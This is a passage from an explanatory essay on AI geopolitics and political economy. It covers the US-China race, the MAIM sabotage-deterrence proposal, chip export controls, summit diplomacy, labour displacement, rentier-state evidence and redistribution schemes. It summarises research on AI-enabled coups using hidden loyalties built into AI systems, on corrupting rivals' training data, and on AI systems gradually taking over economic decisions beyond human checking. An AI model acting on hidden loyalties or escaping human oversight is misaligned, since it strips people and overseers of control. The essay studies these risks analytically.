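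Together the three mechanisms would produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state or group to dominate all the others. The reasoning fails if rivals can quickly steal the leader's methods, if new weapons take years to build in quantity, or if the leader declines to use its advantage while it lasts, as the United States did during its four years as the only nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks theft is likely. He wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished system. He therefore wanted the government to lock the laboratories down, and warned that a country that stole the technology might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

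He also has a moral argument for wanting the United States to win. Past dictatorships eventually fell, often because soldiers or police stopped obeying. A ruler with an army and police force of robots would not face that danger, so a dictatorship that won the race might never end. He thinks a wide lead would also make the technology safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can stop for six months to check that it still controls its systems. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because any government that took the danger seriously would also see what it could gain by cheating.

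### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this reasoning but draw a different conclusion. They argue that if a rival's victory would leave a state at the rival's mercy, the state will sabotage the rival's project first. It would have the same motive if it expected the rival to lose control of the machine, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country. A government that knows this will expect its project to be sabotaged before completion, and so will not make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

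They describe a ladder of escalating attacks. A state begins by spying on the rival company's messages and staff. Next it interferes covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints and nobody knows why. It then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the builder could do little to protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, cost several hundred billion dollars and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

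Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the threatened state has to act in advance, so it must know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's creators have underestimated the difficulty of knowing this. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

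Training a leading system from scratch is easy to detect because it takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings that show up on satellite images. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that other countries might have no warning if the dangerous step took only a small amount of further training on an existing model. It also notes that security at the laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for foreign intelligence services to watch and interfere.

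Hendrycks proposed fully automated AI research as the line that no state should cross. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and no outwardly visible sign would show when human researchers were no longer needed. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' activity on the internet, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to find this easier. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could reliably prevent progress.

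Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has taken down the national grid to test them. States could explain their limits through continuing talks, and the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections. The crux is how fast the final step to superintelligence would be. The critic David Abecassis thinks automated research could get there in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, an intelligence service would have to raise the alarm before it had clear evidence.

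States do sabotage technologies that frighten them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran rebuilt after Stuxnet, which fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would slow AI development but not permanently halt it. They also warn that if AI projects became resistant to hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain. China and the United States could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

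Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about how the contest would end. In Aschenbrenner's version one side wins, while in Hendrycks's version fear stops every side from trying to. In both, relations between the great powers would centre on AI.

### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to count and to withhold than anything else that goes into advanced AI. A few companies design and make the best ones, and most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, with equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. American law applies to many foreign-made chips because their manufacturers use American technology, so Washington can decide who may buy them.

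| Date | US measure |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| 17 October 2023 | Tightens both sets of limits |
| 2 December 2024 | Adds fast memory chips, more equipment and more foreign-made goods |
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with chip limits for most of the world; never enforces it |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a 25% cut of the revenue |
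| 16 November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues these rules, described the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to keep China from buying or making chips critical for military advantage. The 2024 controls, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises, targeted the parts and tools Chinese companies were using to try to build their own chips.

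The rule of November 2026 restricts remote access to the chips. Before it, a Chinese company that could not import them could still rent access to them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or about twenty other restricted countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing power in the clusters that train leading systems. The rule covers chips already installed in a foreign data centre if it later takes on such a customer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,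 Thailand and Brazil also need licences because the US government thinks that buyers there may pass chips on, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report regularly.

The number of chips reaching China illegally became a public dispute in late 2026. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. One company at issue is Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government has reportedly wanted to put on a trade blacklist. Huang says Nvidia complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Britain had similar trouble when it restricted exports of textile machinery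 until 1843, because smugglers and emigrating mechanics took the designs abroad.

The controls are good evidence that this contest is lasting. They began under Joe Biden, and Trump, who scrapped much else that Biden did, has kept and extended them. But he has also traded them away, allowing sales of good chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government that believed a few months' lead would settle the fate of the world would not do that. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. Asked that week about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes both remarks. The sales and the remarks suggest that he sees chips partly as a strategic asset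 and partly as something to bargain with.

His officials disagree among themselves. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule includes an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

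### Public money

Governments are also paying to build their own supply. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. In May 2024 China set up the third round of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion, and in January 2025 it created a separate AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it aimed to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train leading models.

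These sums are large, but American companies are spending far more on data centres than any government is. That is a problem for the industrial analogy, which treats AI as something states control. In chapter summaries on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast that Washington would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, but private companies still build the strongest systems. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Philipp Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts and found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

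Governments have also competed hard over technologies that never became central to world politics. In the 1980s American officials feared that Japan would dominate the memory chip industry and, with it, the next generation of weapons and computers. Washington negotiated a chip agreement with Tokyo in 1986 and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics in 1987. The dispute faded in the 1990s and never determined which countries were allies. Spending and export controls therefore show that governments think AI is important. For AI to be central, governments would also have to judge their other disputes by how those disputes affect AI.

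### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting for December in Miami. In Washington they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The dialogue has that name because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the agreement does not commit either government to believing that machines will surpass people.

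The dialogue has modest aims. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted after the September meeting that the announcement did not specify when the incident channel would open, which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to share. American officials kept advanced chips out of the September talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*.

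Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. Xi instead said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, a point he repeated in Shenzhen, but neither president has offered to slow AI development.

The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the new chip rule. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could have stopped exports of minerals that American factories need. But Xi hugged Trump at the airport, and both governments promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, an economist told The Straits Times that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. Trump's opening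 remarks covered farm exports, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear ambitions, and Xi raised Taiwan during the talks, but neither Trump's remarks nor the Chinese summary mentioned chips. AI was among the hardest matters between the two countries, yet both leaders handled it as one dispute in a larger relationship they were trying to keep calm.

Besides human oversight, Burnham's Manchester Compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to persuade other countries to sign it. The United States and China, both G20 members, could sign such principles without giving up any chips, so their signatures would be weak evidence that the race had slowed.

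### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that people like Aschenbrenner are helping to produce the contest they claim to predict. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative". It argues that if Americans become convinced that China will race for superintelligence, they will start a secret crash programme, which will give Chinese leaders good reason to start one too. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied the existential threats of the twentieth century and argued that governments failed to remove them because each treated them as a matter of national security rather than a danger to humanity as a whole.

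The best evidence for this criticism is that China's conduct in 2024 bore little resemblance to the race Americans were describing. Aschenbrenner himself wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, conceding that it had not. Rendall and colleagues still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on the use of AI, and aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% of their potential users or applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. American politicians have misjudged a rival before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

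American companies also gain from this view, since talking about China helps those that want fewer rules make their case. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called in August 2026 for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Defenders of the race argument can answer that the rivalry began before the talk of a race. China's AI plan came out seven years before *Situational Awareness*. Its national chip fund began in 2014, eight years before the first American controls, so Washington did not create China's wish for self-sufficiency, though it surely strengthened it. A race also does not require bad intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that no authority stands above states, so each must prepare for what others could do. Chinese companies trail the American leaders by months, and a government can redirect a strong industry much faster than it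 can build one.

Rendall and colleagues agree that the fear may sustain itself, and treat that as part of the danger. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may both believe they are ahead, or both believe they are about to fall behind. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make them quick to shoot in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that racing may lead a government to skip precautions and lose control of its own systems, in which case no state wins. They want the United States to improve safety, alone and with China, and to avoid provoking the race.

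Even if critics are right, AI could become the central question between states, because governments have fought long and bitter conflicts over mistaken beliefs. But a contest based on two governments' beliefs about each other might end sooner than one driven by the technology itself, if the governments found a way to check those beliefs.

### States without leading AI companies

Most governments cannot hope to win such a race, and they mainly worry about being at the mercy of whoever does. Putin's wish to prevent a monopoly was an early example. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their best models. But fewer than ten countries have nuclear weapons, and the others cannot make a comparable threat.

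For several of them, the immediate question is access to chips. Malaysia and Singapore host large data centres and sell to both sides. The November rule requires operators there to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and those already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. India has tried to reduce its dependence by paying for its own computing. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme, a large part of it for chips that Indian researchers and start-ups can share. That money helps India use AI but would not pay for a leading model.

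China has made these countries an offer. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The offer serves China's interests because a body based in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over the rules. American chip controls also make it easier for China to present the United States as the country that withholds technology.

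Many governments would rather not choose sides. About 60, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain declined. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular forum where every member state can discuss it. Neither body can make rules for the companies that build the strongest systems.

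## The view that the contest will be over who owns AI and whose work is needed

A country could lead the world in AI and still leave most of its people poorer and less powerful. Those who worry about this expect the main dispute to be within countries, between the owners of the machines and everyone whose work the machines can do. Keeping humans in control of AI would not settle this dispute, because it would leave open "who controls those who control the AI", as the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) puts it in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*.

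This is the old question of who should own capital, with the large difference that people now fear factories will be able to run without workers. The workers in the *Manifesto of the Communist Party* could expect to win because factories could not run without them.

### Why rulers needed ordinary people

People who hold power have rarely given it up without getting something in return. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, write that states have needed work, taxes and military service from their citizens. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a large and willing army has a reason to offer its soldiers the vote. Governments also depend on officials, police and soldiers who can refuse an order, and on a public that mostly pays its taxes without being forced to, so even a dictator has to keep enough of these people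 content.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviewed the research on why democracies arose and came to a similar list. Mass armies and the rising value of educated workers both gave elites something to gain by sharing power. Growing equality gave them less to fear, since poor voters demand less from the rich when the gap is small. He doubts that fear of revolution did much, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are no more democratic than others. That is a weak test, as crowds and strikes can frighten a government without guns. Scholars still dispute how much each cause contributed.

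If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that ran them. Drones and robots could replace soldiers, and software could replace officials. Each replacement would remove one reason to keep the public satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the explicit ways people steer a society, such as voting, from the implicit pressure that comes from a society's need for them. They suspect that the implicit pressure has more influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. On their account, a country could keep holding elections while its leaders had less and less reason to care about voters between elections.

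The last step in the argument is that if power once came from being able to get many people to work and fight, and now comes from machines, it goes to whoever owns the machines. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, say that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power. They use schools to show how the first reason could disappear. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government that no longer gained from educated workers would have no financial reason to pay for one.

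The first step is the best supported, because governments clearly did need these things. The third depends on robots as well as software, since a state that has automated its tax office still needs human soldiers if it cannot automate its infantry. The argument also treats governments as if they cared only about money and survival. Drago and Laine accept that liberal ideas and greater wealth also made states kinder to their citizens, and they expect AI to add to the wealth. But they claim that kindness without an incentive will not last against less kind competitors.

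### Low wages, slow decline or a coup

The mildest forecast comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in *Power and Progress* (2023). They conclude from the history of technology, from the plough to the computer, that better technology does not raise wages by itself. Wages rise when an invention makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Carvalho quotes their judgement that AI's most likely effect was "to further lower wages for many people", not to end work altogether. They want governments to steer research towards tools that help people do more, a quality they call machine usefulness. In their account, work keeps its value, and the political fight is over unions, taxes and which machines companies choose to build.

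Carvalho admires the book but thinks it covers only the ordinary bad outcomes. It assumes that AI will often do a job no better than the person it displaces, but AI has already passed that limit in programming, where systems in 2026 can finish a day's skilled work unaided. Drago and Laine describe how AI that outperforms people could spread through a company. They imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The company stops hiring juniors, then dismisses those it has, and each later system replaces a layer of managers above them. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to competitors. They admit that regulation, unions, cautious investors and work that relies on personal trust could all slow this down.

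Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had already argued in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* that automation could remove the conditions that helped democracy spread. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only two hundred. To explain its rise, he borrowed a theory from Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landowners feared democracy because voters could divide up their land. Factory owners feared it less, because a factory cut into pieces is worth little and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from taxpayer-funded schools. Garfinkel argued that if automation were complete, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, most people would live on welfare payments, and the rich would again have much to lose from voters. He guessed that there was about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people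 will live in democracies in a thousand years, and warned that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm. Acemoglu's theory of democracy leads to a much darker conclusion here than his book on technology does, almost entirely because the two conclusions rest on different expectations of how much human work AI will take over.

People who expect AI to take over nearly all work still disagree about who would then be in charge. Drago and Laine mostly expect human owners to be, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody may be. They argue that companies that let AI make decisions about investment and suppliers would outcompete companies that insisted on human approval, and that governments would feel the same pressure from rival governments. Owners would hand over one decision after another for sensible reasons, until AI systems were directing most of the economy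 at a scale and speed that no person could check. In the milder version, strong growth and comfortable lives hide the fact that people no longer decide anything important. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technical progress for granted, and it is right that a good deal depends on this assumption. If AI stopped improving while people were still needed for a third of all tasks, the result would look more like the one described in *Power and Progress*, with a long quarrel over pay for the remaining work.

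A small group might use AI to seize power before any of this happens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that seizing a government has always taken many willing people, and that even dictators rely on others to keep power. AI more capable than the best human experts could change that in three ways. Its developers could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. Someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to the systems best at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Forethought, the research group that published the report, thinks that the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officers, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

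A coup doesn't require mass unemployment. A conspirator needs to replace with AI only the few thousand soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, while an owner who wants to do without the public has to replace hundreds of millions of workers. So a coup could come much earlier than the slow decline, without any warning in the employment figures.

The remedies also conflict. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy from more than one supplier. Carvalho wants strong competition policy. Both proposals aim to prevent a monopoly. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes people out, because whoever keeps humans involved loses to whoever doesn't. Breaking up the largest AI company would reduce the risk of a takeover by its owner, but it might speed up the replacement of people by AI.

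### The arithmetic of wages and profits

Economists have a standard formula for how workers and owners divide what an economy produces. If the economy uses an amount K of capital and L of labour, and each earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

capital income ÷ labour income = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (K ÷ L)^((s − 1) ÷ s)

The number a reflects how heavily production relies on capital, and s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose workers receive two thirds of income, close to the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues report for the United States over more than a century. Capital income is then half of labour income. Measure capital in units that make K ÷ L equal to 1 at the start, so a is one third, and let capital per worker rise tenfold.

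If s is 2, the exponent is one half. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the ratio of capital income to labour income rises from 0.5 to 1.58, and the labour share falls to 1 ÷ 2.58, or 39%. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and workers receive 95% of income. This happens when machines are useless without operators, because owners with ten times as many machines have to compete for the same number of people. If capital can replace labour perfectly, the exponent is 1, the ratio rises to 5, and workers receive 17%.

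The same assumptions also give the wage itself, taking output at the start to be $100 per worker:

| After capital per worker rises tenfold | Output per worker | Wages | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $67 | $33 | 67% |
| s = 0.5 | $143 | $136 | $7 | 95% |
| s = 1 | $215 | $144 | $72 | 67% |
| s = 2 | $296 | $115 | $181 | 39% |
| Perfect replacement | $400 | $67 | $333 | 17% |

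Wages do not fall in any row, but in the last row workers gain nothing even though output quadruples. When s is 2, workers earn 72% more than before, but their share of income falls sharply because owners' income grows more than fivefold. Whether these workers would revolt or be grateful is a political question outside the scope of the formula.

Most economists who have estimated s from past data put it below 1. Robert Chirinko, who surveyed the research in 2008, favoured a range of 0.4 to 0.6, which would mean that more capital raises the labour share. But those estimates are for buildings, vehicles and ordinary machines. An AI system that can do a whole job is closer to an extra worker whom somebody owns, and for that kind of capital s could be very high. Economists cannot estimate it from the past century's data because such systems did not exist then.

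The formula also assumes a fixed method of production, whereas automation changes which tasks need a person and can make wages fall. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet as AI takes over the last tasks. In a variant where AI cannot do some tasks, wages drop sharply and later recover. The formula omits land and energy too, although owners of scarce land could take a growing share of income if everything else became abundant. And it has only one kind of worker, so it cannot represent a plumber gaining while an accountant loses.

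Optimists also use trade theory to argue that people would still have work, an argument that The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025) explains and then rejects. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the better one gains most by concentrating on the goods where its advantage is greatest. Similarly, people could do the jobs that were not worth an AI system's limited time. The Strategist answers that this time may not stay limited, since companies are adding computing capacity very quickly. The cost of AI also limits pay. If an AI system can do a job for $10,000 a year, few employers will pay a person much more than that for the same work. Trade theory makes it likely that people would find work, but the work might not pay enough to live on.

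The formula's largest omission is that it gives the income of capital but does not show who owns it. If every worker held an equal share of the capital, the last row of the table would be best for them, at $400 each. Without any capital, they would earn $67 in that row, no more than at the start and less than in any of the three rows between.

### Governments that already live without their citizens' taxes

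What political scientists call *rentier states*, countries whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, are one place to look for evidence that a state stops listening to its people once it doesn't need their money. Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of such countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. They think AI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes huge sums to develop, a few companies and governments control it, and its owners can earn money without employing many people.

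The political scientist Michael Ross made the classic case in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even at similar levels of income, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, so people demand less accountability. The second is that these governments can pay for more police and soldiers. The third is that oil makes a country richer without moving its people into the schools and skilled jobs that came before democracy elsewhere.

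Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticized this method in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other differences. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, by keeping a country from developing other industries. They therefore followed each country through time, in some cases from 1800, and tested whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found that it did not, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with slightly more democracy.

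In their reply, *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined the evidence and found that oil had hindered moves to democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. If so, both sides were partly right, because the long period Haber and Menaldo studied combines decades in which rulers received little of the money with decades in which they received nearly all of it.

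That matters for AI because private companies own the strongest systems. In 2022, according to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching the corporate tax share, since a government that came to depend on taxing a few AI companies would be approaching the position of an oil state. Nationalising those companies, which some people propose as a way to share the gains, would put a government in that position at once. Leaving them private carries the risk, described by Carvalho, that they could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

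Countries with similar oil income and similar rulers have also given their people very different lives. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to spend on the public when they feel threatened. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in southern Oman backed by Marxist South Yemen, so he had good reason to win people over.

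Oman is evidence against the claim that people lose everything once their work is not needed. Omanis got hospitals because their ruler feared them, not because he needed their taxes. But people would lose that leverage if AI could watch for dissent and robots could put it down. The rulers of rentier states have always had to worry that their soldiers might change sides, so the history of oil states can't show how a government without that worry would behave.

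Norway's history supports the optimists. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Andersen and Ross's result is about countries that failed to become democratic, not democracies that stopped being democratic. On the evidence from oil, an established democracy would probably survive a large income from AI.

### Two popes on work and machines

The Catholic Church has explicitly treated AI as the successor to the industrial labour question. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the first great industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135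 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*.

In the earlier letter, *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke little better than slavery, but he rejected the socialist cure. People work in order to own something, he argued, and a worker who saves and buys a plot of land holds his wages in another form, so abolishing private property would rob him first. He wrote that employers must respect their workers' dignity and not value them "solely for their physical powers", and that workers must do the work they have freely agreed to and avoid violence. He also called for wages that could support a frugal worker, defended workers' associations, and wanted the law to help as many people as possible to become owners.

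Leo XIII thought owners and workers could live in peace because they needed each other: "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital." AI threatens that mutual need. It also threatens the worker's path to property, which began with a wage. If both disappear, what remains of *Rerum Novarum* is the belief that people have a dignity that does not depend on their usefulness, and the hope that ownership can be widely spread.

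Leo XIV has also warned against leaving decisions about life and death to machines. A rule that only humans may order or refuse the use of force would preserve one of the oldest kinds of leverage people have had over their rulers. After *Rerum Novarum* appeared in 1891, Catholics took years to found the unions and parties that drew on it, so it is too early to look for anything similar from *Magnifica Humanitas*.

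### Taxing the machines or owning them

The simplest reply to this argument is that people can vote to tax the owners. In the last row of the table above, a 20% tax on capital income would raise $67 per worker, enough to double what a worker without capital lives on, and owners would still have eight times their original income. Real taxes would raise less, because profits are easier to move abroad than oilfields. Drago and Laine think competition between states would discourage any one of them from imposing such a tax.

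They and Carvalho have a deeper objection. Voters can tax owners only if elections still decide policy, and according to the leverage theory, elections decide policy because rulers need the voters. Carvalho expects that elites who no longer needed workers would have no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and would have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public schooling.

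Pensioners are a good counterexample to the leverage theory. Most do no paid work and none can be conscripted, yet rich democracies spend far more on the old than on the unemployed, and politicians who threaten pensions tend to regret it. Votes alone have protected pensioners, though a defender of the theory could fairly reply that they are safe because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever had almost everybody in the pensioners' position.

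Proposals to share the gains from AI differ mainly in how easily they can be reversed, and a promise that a company makes before it becomes rich appears easy to revise. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reached a noticeable fraction of the world economy. OpenAI had made a similar promise when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its restructuring of October 2025, which left the non-profit with about a quarter of the company.

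A basic income depends on whichever government is in power. The Strategist calls it only the beginning, because people would also have to find standing and purpose outside paid work. Acemoglu and Johnson dislike it because they think it accepts the idea that most people have nothing to contribute.

Public ownership of shares goes further. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed a fund that would pay every adult citizen. Each year, large American companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would contribute cash worth 2.5% of the value of their land. Two oil economies, Norway and Alaska, already run similar funds. Norway's is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and the government plans to spend only about 3% of it a year. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment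 to help close a budget gap, so even a popular fund is vulnerable to political decisions.

Individuals could own the capital directly, as Leo XIII wished. A shareholder has a legal claim that doesn't depend on the next election, and pension funds already give millions of workers a stake. But the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of all the shares that households own. People who live from one wage to the next cannot afford to buy shares, and if wages fall before others have bought in, they may not be able to either. Drago and Laine would rather give people control of the AI itself. They want developers to build tools that extend what a person can do and, later, AI systems that answer to individual users. But if such a tool lets one analyst do the work of ten, an employer can dismiss the other nine.

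### Conflict without strikes

Industrial workers made ownership a central question because they had the means to fight over it. They worked together in large numbers and could stop production by striking. If AI replaced labour as this view predicts, more people would have a grievance, but they would lose their most effective weapon, because strikes would do little harm to a company that runs on software. Kulveit and colleagues add that police with good enough AI could predict and prevent protests.

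Ownership of AI could determine who has power without ever passing the party test or the conflict test, if those who lost out organised too late. For it to become a lasting division, people would have to mobilise while employers, tax collectors and armies still needed them. Unlike the first factory workers, they would already have votes and parties to turn to. Drago and Laine expect the first people to lose their jobs to be office workers in large firms, who have education, savings and experience of getting governments to listen.

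However, their interests are less uniform than those of factory workers. A dismissed lawyer whose pension fund is full of AI shares is both an owner and a displaced worker, and an electrician who builds data centres may be better paid than ever. Owners would have good reason to widen such differences. Paying a modest dividend early might prevent more unrest than paying a large one after people had begun to organise.

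## The view that AI will be one issue among many

The forecasts of a Terran war, a race between states and a struggle with the owners of the machines all depend on the assumption that AI will change society faster than existing parties, courts and ministries can adjust. Many economists, historians and computer scientists doubt this. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and politics to remain mainly about pay, prices, borders and war.

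### Why a powerful technology might spread slowly

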